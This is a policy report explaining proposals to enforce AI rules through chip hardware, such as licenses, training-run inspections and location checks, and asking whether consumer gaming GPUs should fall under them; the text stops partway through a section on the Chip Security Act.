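# On-chip governance of AI hardware and whether it should reach consumer chips

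## What on-chip governance is, and how data-center chips differ from consumer chips

On-chip governance means enforcing rules on artificial intelligence through the processors that developers use to train and run it. Its proponents want chipmakers to build security features into AI chips. These features would either stop a chip from working without a license or give an outside party, such as a government agency or a treaty body, evidence of how the owner uses the chip. Researchers call these features on-chip mechanisms or hardware-enabled mechanisms. They can be in the chip itself, in attached hardware or in the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

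Most of the argument comes from two texts. In one of them, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The title refers to catching a run on the scale of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit meant the method both for states overseeing their own companies and for rival states checking one another. The precedent is nuclear arms control. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and international inspectors verify that countries keep their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

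*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that features on the chip could enforce US export controls more precisely and could later support international agreements on AI. At the time, the United States was restricting exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers were getting around the restrictions, and wider ones would have cost American chipmakers sales and annoyed partner countries. The report recommends that the White House set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology to get such features into every data-center AI chip under export control.

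Both texts focus on data-center chips, meaning processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are used by the thousand for AI workloads. Both also leave open some extension to consumer chips, the processors in personal computers, especially gaming graphics cards (GPUs) such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Shavit writes that policing small-scale AI in hardware would mean surveilling people's own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but adds that it may be possible to retrofit consumer chips for monitoring if rule-breakers learn to train large models on them. CNAS wants the mechanisms "primarily" on data-center chips, but says limited ones on consumer GPUs may be useful if those GPUs ever come under export control. Critics expect the features to reach personal devices eventually. Defenders answer that the restriction to data-center chips follows from how AI training works, because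 gaming cards are poorly suited to the large training runs at issue.

### Why large training runs make chips a point of control

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. The largest networks have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the list into shards and place one on each chip. At each step, every chip computes its part of the correction to the weights (the gradient) and exchanges large blocks of numbers with the others. The chips must finish this exchange before the next step can begin. A big run repeats this thousands or millions of times, over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips.

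Shavit gives figures for how many H100s it would take to train large models in a year if the chips ran continuously at full speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which would require ten H100s. Google's PaLM, from 2022, would require 82. A model trained on Chinchilla's recipe with a trillion weights, still a projection in 2023, would require about 4,000, and one with ten trillion would require about 412,000. Real training runs use more chips because developers do not want to wait a year and chips never run at full speed.

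A stock of that size is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and most of the buyers are data-center operators who already track their equipment. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the size that efficient training chips require. But an outside observer cannot see what the chips are used for. Training a useful model takes the same machines as training a model for criminals, and the two runs differ at most in their code and data. A government that can only count chips must allow both runs or ban both. Evidence from inside the chip would let it allow one and ban the other, which is the main attraction of on-chip governance.

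The argument assumes, as Shavit concedes at the outset, that the most capable models, and so the most dangerous ones, will continue to need very large training runs. Researchers disagree sharply about that. The argument also doesn't cover small-scale training or running a finished model (inference). Inference needs far less traffic between chips than training, so someone with a copy of the weights may be able to run the model on gaming cards. In addition, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and many of those lack the security features that monitoring would need.

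### The security techniques

The proposals combine a few techniques that the computer industry already uses. The simplest is firmware signing. A manufacturer attaches a digital signature to each approved version of the firmware, and the chip loads only versions with a valid signature. Similarly, an iPhone installs only applications that Apple has authorized.

An attacker who can rewrite the component that checks the signature can bypass the check. Designers therefore put the check, and the secret keys it depends on, in a hardware root of trust, a small piece of circuitry that ordinary software cannot alter. Many PCs have one called a Trusted Platform Module, which many multiplayer games now use to help prevent cheating.

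A chip with a root of trust can also give someone far away evidence of its hardware and the software it is running, a process called remote attestation. The chip signs a report with one of its protected keys, and the recipient can check mathematically that the report is genuine. CNAS gives the example of Google, which remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Phones commonly keep fingerprint data in one. In on-chip governance, such an environment can work out a fact about private data, such as how much computation a training run took, so that an outsider can rely on the answer without seeing the data.

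These protections work best against software attacks, but a chip's owner can also attack the hardware in a laboratory. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access is enough to defeat both signed firmware and attestation. Chip designers can respond with tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware. Tamper-evident hardware leaves a mark that an inspector can find, but does not prevent the attack. Tamper-proof hardware either withstands the attack or stops working when someone tries it. Many card payment terminals, for example, erase their keys when someone opens the case. CNAS says tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and that full tamper-proofing could make visits less necessary. It also warns that commercial versions of these techniques typically do not defend against a well-funded attacker with physical access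 to the hardware.

### How the two kinds of chip differ

Data-center chips differ from consumer chips mainly in the speed of the links between them. In 2023, Shavit gave figures of 900 gigabytes a second for the server version of the H100 and 64 for the RTX 4090, a factor of fourteen. Gaming cards have little use for fast links because a game normally runs on a single card, but large-scale training depends on them. Engineers usually spread the training work by dividing single matrix calculations among chips (tensor parallelism), giving different chips different batches of examples (data parallelism), or both, and each method repeatedly moves large matrices between chips.

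Data-center chips also have higher peak performance than consumer chips, move data to and from their memory faster, and generally use less energy for the same work, but they cost far more. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the price of a high-end gaming card at less than a tenth of a data-center GPU's. On paper, the gaming card offers three to six times as much performance per dollar. However, IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035.

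Those numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a third of the speed for a tenth of the price is still a bargain, at least before counting power, networking and buildings. Most AI developers avoid gaming cards for practical reasons. The driver software was written for other purposes, the cards are the wrong shape for server racks, and buyers get little support or warranty coverage. IAPS thinks a determined buyer could overcome these problems with substantial engineering effort.

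One of the barriers is purely legal. Nvidia's driver license for its GeForce gaming cards forbids using the cards in data centers. This deters companies that need Nvidia's goodwill, but probably has much less effect on those that buy through resellers abroad. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the two product lines apart, since customers who can make do with gaming cards will not pay ten times as much for data-center chips. In recent years, it has deliberately limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. IAPS points out that Nvidia's incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only AI-capable product that American firms could sell to China.

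### What the US export rules cover

Export law sorts chips by other criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, assigns classification numbers to the products it controls. In October 2022 it created 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the limits because the agency had learned that some chips below the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

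The 2023 rule scores each chip by its "total processing performance". According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), this is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 16,000. A chip falls in the top tier, 3A090.a, if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high "performance density", which relates the score to the area of silicon. BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around the rule by pooling many smaller data-center chips. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. Neither measure includes link speed, the feature that matters most in Shavit's account.

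Gaming cards get faster with each generation, so a limit on raw performance alone would eventually cover many of them. BIS therefore added the designed-or-marketed test, which exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, so long as the chips score below 4,800.

Consumer chips at 4,800 or more do fall under 3A090, but BIS created a license exception for them called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). To ship to China under NAC, an exporter notifies BIS before the first delivery on a purchase order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to look at the case, and they can refuse. The exception does not extend to military buyers. It does extend to the weaker data-center chips, so the 2023 rule treated exports to China as follows:

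| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 4,800 or more | License, with a presumption of denial | NAC exception, after notice to BIS |
| Score of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial | Exempt from 3A090 |
| Within the limits of 3A090.b | NAC exception, after notice to BIS | Exempt from 3A090 |

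The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card, scores above 4,800, which was enough to bring it under the controls. Nvidia then made a reduced version, the RTX 4090D, which CSET lists among the chips that American designers cut down for the Chinese market by disabling processing cores or links. CNAS would put on-chip mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if they come under export control, and it cites the new notification requirement as a sign that some may in the future. CNAS would prefer chipmakers to avoid the problem by making their consumer and data-center chips more distinct.

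Two rules from 2026 changed how BIS applies this system but not the classification numbers. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new terms for license applications. Under the Federal Register text, a product's shipments to China and Macau may total no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

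A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also covers remote use. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS (2026) said the new rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

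The same rule extends the general license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme. NAC is older than the scheme, so the repeal does not by itself remove the exception for consumer chips.

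A rule for chip factories also still uses the designed-or-marketed wording. When a factory receives an advanced design from a company that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers, and the November rule gives it fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The new control on remote access, by contrast, depends on where a chip is installed. It covers nearly everything under 3A090, so on its face a gaming card that scores above 4,800 counts toward the 12 million once someone installs it in such a data center.

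## How the proposed mechanisms work and what they reveal about users

After a chip leaves the seller, BIS has to rely on trade records, industry tips and occasional checks abroad to work out where it went. Smugglers often evade detection. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Emily Tavenner of CSET cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. On-chip mechanisms would add evidence from the chip itself, but the designs differ in how much they collect. CNAS's design would stop an unlicensed chip from working. Shavit's would let an inspector establish what a chip had been used to train. Location verification would establish only roughly where a chip is.

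### CNAS's security module and operating license

CNAS wants a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date, and would stop the chip from running if they were not. When the manufacturer patched a security hole, the owner would have to install the patch to keep using the chip. The module could also require an operating license, a digital key for that one chip that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS compares this to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. The issuer could refuse to renew the license if the owner had acquired the chip in violation of export controls, or if the user refused a legally required check.

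The issuer of a bare license learns very little. It has to know which chip needs a key and whether the chip's owner still qualifies, but not what the chip is computing. It also learns that somebody still wants to run the chip and, if the request comes over the internet, probably the network address.

The issuer learns more from what CNAS calls verification. A user makes a claim about a workload, such as how much computation a training run took, and the chip's trusted execution environment confirms it. The weights and training data stay with the developer. CNAS was thinking of a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above a certain size. It suggests that chips could also confirm which dataset a developer used, and cites a protocol that Shavit published with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud in 2023.

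How much stays private depends on which claims the issuer demands. The module that confirms a single number could also make renewal depend on a detailed account of the user's work. CNAS considers this flexibility an advantage because governments could require the features now, leave them unused, and switch them on as threats change. Owners would therefore have to trust future rule-makers as well as the circuitry.

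In a 2025 series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, James Petrie and colleagues propose sealing an open-source processor into a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, so that rival parties could audit the design and update the rules it enforces. Petrie's embedded off-switch, also from 2025, would spread thousands of small license-checking circuits across the chip, so an attacker could not remove the license requirement by defeating a single module.

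How much protection a chip needs depends on who has it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to attack the hardware. A covert adversary will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so tamper-evident hardware can deter it. An open adversary, such as a smuggler who will never admit an inspector, calls for tamper-proof hardware. Smuggling is thus the hardest case for the technology, yet CNAS considers export enforcement its most promising near-term use.

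CNAS proposes introducing the mechanisms in stages. Chipmakers would begin with a firmware update that puts an early form of the license on exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to countries where diversion is likely. They would then add tamper-evident hardware and work toward full tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. At each stage, the government would pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, and the Commerce Department would allow exports to riskier places only as the features proved effective. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequately secure hardware with as little as 18 months of intensive work, or as much as four years. Chips already in use could get the firmware but not the new circuitry.

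### Shavit's inspections of training runs

Shavit's scheme leaves a record that lets one party, the Verifier, check afterwards whether the chips' owner, the Prover, broke an agreed rule. It does not block any computation. The agreed rule might limit the computation that goes into a model, the kind of data the model trains on or its score on a test of dangerous abilities.

The record starts with weight snapshots. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard of weights in its memory to storage that the Prover controls. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that identifies it. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, but if the Prover later hands over the weights, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier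 trusts. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights before each snapshot.

A single shard is uninformative by itself, but training is nearly deterministic, so the same settings, random seed and sequence of data produce almost the same weights every time, and any other training process is very unlikely to produce a given shard. The Prover therefore keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the data in order, and periodic checkpoints (full copies of the weights). For every snapshot found, the Prover must supply a transcript that leads to it.

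Repeating the whole training run to test the transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so Shavit borrows a shortcut that Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 for proving who trained a model. The Verifier picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and measures how far the result is from the recorded weights. A small difference is acceptable because hardware noise makes exact repetition impossible.

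These tests would take place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. The Prover later loads the real transcript into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. The Verifier learns whether the Prover passed and sees the hashes and some basic measurements, such as the distance between checkpoints, but never sees the data, settings or weights. But someone who already has a copy of a document can hash it and look for a match among the Prover's hashes, unless the Prover mixes in secret random values.

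The Verifier must also know that the Prover has declared all its chips. Shavit proposes an international directory that follows each chip from the factory to its final owner and records later sales and losses. Inspectors then visit a random sample of the chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The directory necessarily reveals how many chips each owner has, although Shavit would allow exemptions for the few individuals who buy data-center chips.

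### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Shavit gives a formula for the number of inspections:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of catching the run that the Verifier wants.
- H is the size of the run, in arithmetic operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day.
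- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes in a day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip that took part saved at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that one inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed to reach the target p. The last factor lowers that number when a run extends over several periods, because inspectors then have several chances to find evidence.

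Training Chinchilla would take a single H100 6,670 days, or about 222 H100s 30 days. Suppose that the Prover owns 100,000 chips, inspectors work in 30-day periods, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A given chip then has a 0.22% chance of having taken part in the run, and a participating chip has a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot, so inspecting one chip has about a 0.21% chance of finding evidence. To catch the run with 90% probability, inspectors must check about 1,090 chips a month, or 13,300 a year. If the Prover owned 10 million chips, they would have to check 1.33 million a year.

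Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy a larger share of the chips. Shavit's other figures use the same assumptions:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
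| Chinchilla's recipe, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla's recipe, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla's recipe, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Detecting a training run the size of Chinchilla's among 10 million H100s would take more than 1,300. The scheme would also need more inspectors as the world's stock of chips grows, and if faster chips or better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. It therefore suits rules about the very largest runs, because smaller runs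 take many more inspectors to detect.

A Prover gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to hit one of them, but it also gives inspectors more rounds, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely. The formula applies only to runs of at least 2H operations, because a snapshot from the first H can't show that the run would pass the threshold. A Verifier can compensate by halving H.

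Undeclared chips are a bigger gap, because random sampling from a directory would never find them. Training the model with a trillion weights would take about 49,000 H100s for 30 days. If the 450,000 chips in Tavenner's estimate were as fast as H100s, they could train nine such models at once.

### What Shavit leaves unsolved

The scheme depends on telling a real transcript from a forged one, and nobody had a proven way to do this when Shavit wrote. Other researchers had already fooled the original version of Jia's test. Shavit's problem is harder, because the Prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to put more resources into a forgery than into the original run. A crude forger could claim that the snapshot was the random starting point and that training had not begun. Another could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

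Shavit suggests partial defenses. Verifiers could require the Prover to generate the starting weights from a short, known seed, which would expose both tricks. They could also require it to commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what a snapshot will contain. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and much of the data does not exist in advance. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, which might deter cheating but would not prove that none had occurred.

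The chips also run climate models and other programs that have nothing to do with neural networks. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training, and accepts that some chips must be exempt for now. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory. One solution, which Shavit calls "more invasive", is to let chips run only code approved by a server that the Verifier trusts, giving the Verifier a say over every program.

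Owners would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a shard from a student's experiment can't be told apart from one from a giant model without the transcript. Everyone who trains on a monitored chip would therefore have to keep records, even though the rules concern only the largest models. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, but doesn't estimate the actual overhead.

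### Location verification and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location verification requires much less, and it is the closest of these mechanisms to everyday use. A server at a known place (a landmark server) sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be no farther from the server than the speed of light times the reply time, divided by two.

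Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometers away. It cannot be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. A late reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network can also cause delays. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

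The checker learns the chip's identity and approximate position. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) explains that the method does not expose the data on the chip or its exact location. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals do not get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares timed signals with other ways to locate chips, including physical inspections, video inspections and inventory software. It finds that only timed signals and physical inspections give results that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET recommends timing as the main method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of timing at about 20 miles at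 best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even small delays affect the result.

The calculation also assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key that identifies it. They propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests.

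Cost estimates vary. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The chips themselves may need only new firmware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In the more than 10 million scenarios it simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. This does not establish how much smuggling timed signals would stop, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that the deterrent effect is unknowable.

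Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, though it leaves more to the customer than CSET would like. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). The tool is free and estimates location from communication delays and data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can therefore collect more than a timed signal does, including data on chip performance.

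On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, which will use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. At the time of the announcement, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips. CSET, by contrast, recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after resale.

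Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also did not say what happens to companies that refuse or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. The tool relies on signed reports that it can produce only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on older H100s, although Transformer describes a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

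The requirement also applies to companies that rent out chips, but a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That difference is decisive under the remote-access rule of November 2026, and a cloud company has to check its customers to establish it.

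## Whether the line between data-center and consumer chips holds

Shavit and CNAS both limit on-chip governance to data-center chips, but each names a condition that could change this. Shavit says consumer chips might come into scope if people learned to do large-scale training on them. For CNAS, the scope depends on which chips the US government puts under export control.

### What the two texts allow

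Shavit promises that the system will not affect how individuals use their own computers, and considers its inability to stop small-scale training a safeguard, because this limits what an authoritarian government could do with it. Shavit accepts that the system would therefore not detect terrorists who trained a small vision model for a drone on a few gaming cards, or who ran a copy of a large model that somebody else had trained illegally.

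An appendix describes three possible responses if rule-breakers manage to train large models on consumer chips. Inspectors could search for the data centers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency searches for undeclared nuclear facilities. Governments could regulate the high-capacity network switches that a big cluster of gaming cards might need. The third option, and the only one that changes the cards themselves, is for governments to retrofit them, for example by permanently attaching a host processor to each one.

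Retrofitting is in tension with Shavit's ethical objection to policing personal computers, but the two are compatible if only large collections of cards are retrofitted. The objection concerns individuals, while the appendix concerns "bad actors" with enough cards for a large run, whose chips must be detected before they can be retrofitted. An inspector who found 10,000 gaming cards in a warehouse could fit monitors to them without touching anybody's PC. However, Shavit does not state that restriction. If the retrofit needed some preparation at the factory, the manufacturer would have to prepare every card, because it cannot know which ones will end up in a warehouse.

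CNAS's condition for "limited mechanisms" on consumer GPUs is easier to meet. The RTX 4090 already fell under 3A090 in January 2024, when CNAS treated export control of these chips as a future possibility. Exporters could usually still ship it to China under the NAC exception, so whether it counts as "export-controlled" depends on the definition, but on a literal reading it does.

### Gaming cards as a substitute for data-center chips

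The IAPS study of consumer GPUs is the most direct test of the engineering premise. IAPS asked how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible, and simulated three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** the buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and export policy on gaming cards stayed the same.
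- **Massive investment:** they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because BIS would probably react, and used it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** they have less access to legal imports and must smuggle some of the cards.

A well-funded effort could stockpile hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by roughly a factor of three. The stockpile would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. It would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

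IAPS also disagrees with Shavit about why gaming cards lag behind data-center chips. Shavit emphasizes slow links, while IAPS attributes most of the remaining gap to lower peak performance and slower memory. If IAPS is right, a buyer with enough money can overcome the gap.

Part of the period covered by the IAPS study's forecasts has now passed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a stockpiler on IAPS's schedule would reach that scale years after the leading developers. Smuggling of data-center chips has also turned out to be much more extensive than the study's focus on gaming cards might suggest. At IAPS's ratio of three gaming cards to one data-center chip for large training runs, the 450,000 smuggled chips in Tavenner's estimate could do the work of about 1.35 million gaming cards, within the range that IAPS thought would take a decade to collect.

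Chinese buyers used gaming cards too, but on a smaller scale. IAPS cited news reports of workshops that upgraded the cards' memory or rebuilt them to fit data centers, and of resellers that stockpiled them. It concluded that Chinese users were probably running small or moderate AI workloads on them. Whether they would run larger ones depended mostly on the alternatives, which were Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

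If controls on data-center chips succeed, pressure to extend them to consumer chips could grow. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes renting data-center chips harder, and location checks are supposed to make smuggling them harder. If both work, gaming cards become more attractive, unless Chinese factories can make up the shortfall.

IAPS nevertheless advised BIS to keep the distinction for the time being. Nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around, though IAPS hoped one would eventually replace the designed-or-marketed test. It wanted BIS to watch where gaming cards went and to refuse the license exception for any future card that was highly suitable for large AI workloads. It also urged chipmakers to void the warranty on cards found in data centers. These measures apply to sales and support, and none requires a mechanism on the card.

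### Training over slow links

When Shavit wrote in 2023, a few researchers had suggested that large-scale training over slow links was possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. Later projects made it practical for models of moderate size. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 groups of eight H100s spread over three continents. Each group trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the groups combined their changes, which they compressed to a quarter of the usual size. Together, these measures cut the traffic between groups about 400-fold.

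INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that is 6 × 10²² operations, or about a tenth of Chinchilla's total. The run showed that a developer does not need all its chips in one building. But each copy of the model ran on H100s with fast links between them, so the run did not show that gaming cards would be enough.

Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so one copy of a model with 10 billion weights takes up 160 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least seven cards. A copy of a model with a trillion weights would need nearly 700, and those cards would have to exchange data constantly. Prime Intellect's method reduces the traffic between copies of a model but not the traffic within each copy, which grows as models get larger.

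Reinforcement learning weakens this barrier because much of the work is inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, which scattered machines can do with little traffic between them. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, partly on computers that outside contributors volunteered. The more of a model's training takes this form, the more of it can move to chips that Shavit's scheme would not monitor. Updating the weights centrally still benefits from fast links.

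The engineering premise has held up better for the largest models than for small and medium ones. A cluster of gaming cards big enough to train a frontier model would also need a conspicuous building with a large power supply, so inspectors could look for the building first, as Shavit suggests.

### How small a cluster the rules should reach

That answer works only if the rules concern very large runs, and some proposals set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

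The argument for such a low threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation each year, so a threshold that seems safe today may not be safe in five years. A group could also split its chips among many small sites and combine them over the internet, as Prime Intellect did. If a single violation could be catastrophic, as MIRI believes, the treaty needs a wide margin of safety. Shavit accepts part of this argument and expects to compensate for better algorithms by gradually extending enforcement to smaller numbers of chips, but only specialized ones.

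*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a much higher threshold. It examines how states could check one another's AI development and deployment when the work uses thousands of high-end chips for months. At that scale, verifiers can focus on a few large facilities and leave everyone else alone.

By Shavit's figures, 16 H100s would need about 14 months to train Chinchilla, while 2,000 could train it 27 times in three months. A rule at Baker's scale would miss many runs that MIRI wants to prevent, but inspectors enforcing a rule at MIRI's scale would have to find clusters that fit in a single room.

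The lower threshold also makes it harder to justify treating data-center and consumer chips differently. By the export rule's measure, about 50 RTX 4090s have the raw performance of 16 H100s. A university laboratory or a large gaming café might own that many. If the treaty counted gaming cards by raw performance, its inspectors would have to check such places. If it excluded them, a violator could buy gaming cards instead. The switch would hamper a small training run less than a frontier run, because small models need less traffic between chips. Restricting the treaty to data-center chips is therefore much easier to defend with a high threshold than with a low one.

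### From the Chip Security Act to the defense bill

American lawmakers have been revising the line between data-center and consumer chips in a bill about smuggling. In May 2025, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed location verification for exported AI chips in the *Chip Security Act*. The bill applied to everything under 3A090, 4A090 and two related export-control codes, with no exception for consumer products, so it covered the RTX 4090. Press reports pointed this out and said it also covered the newer RTX 5090. Supporters replied that they meant the bill to cover only data-center chips.

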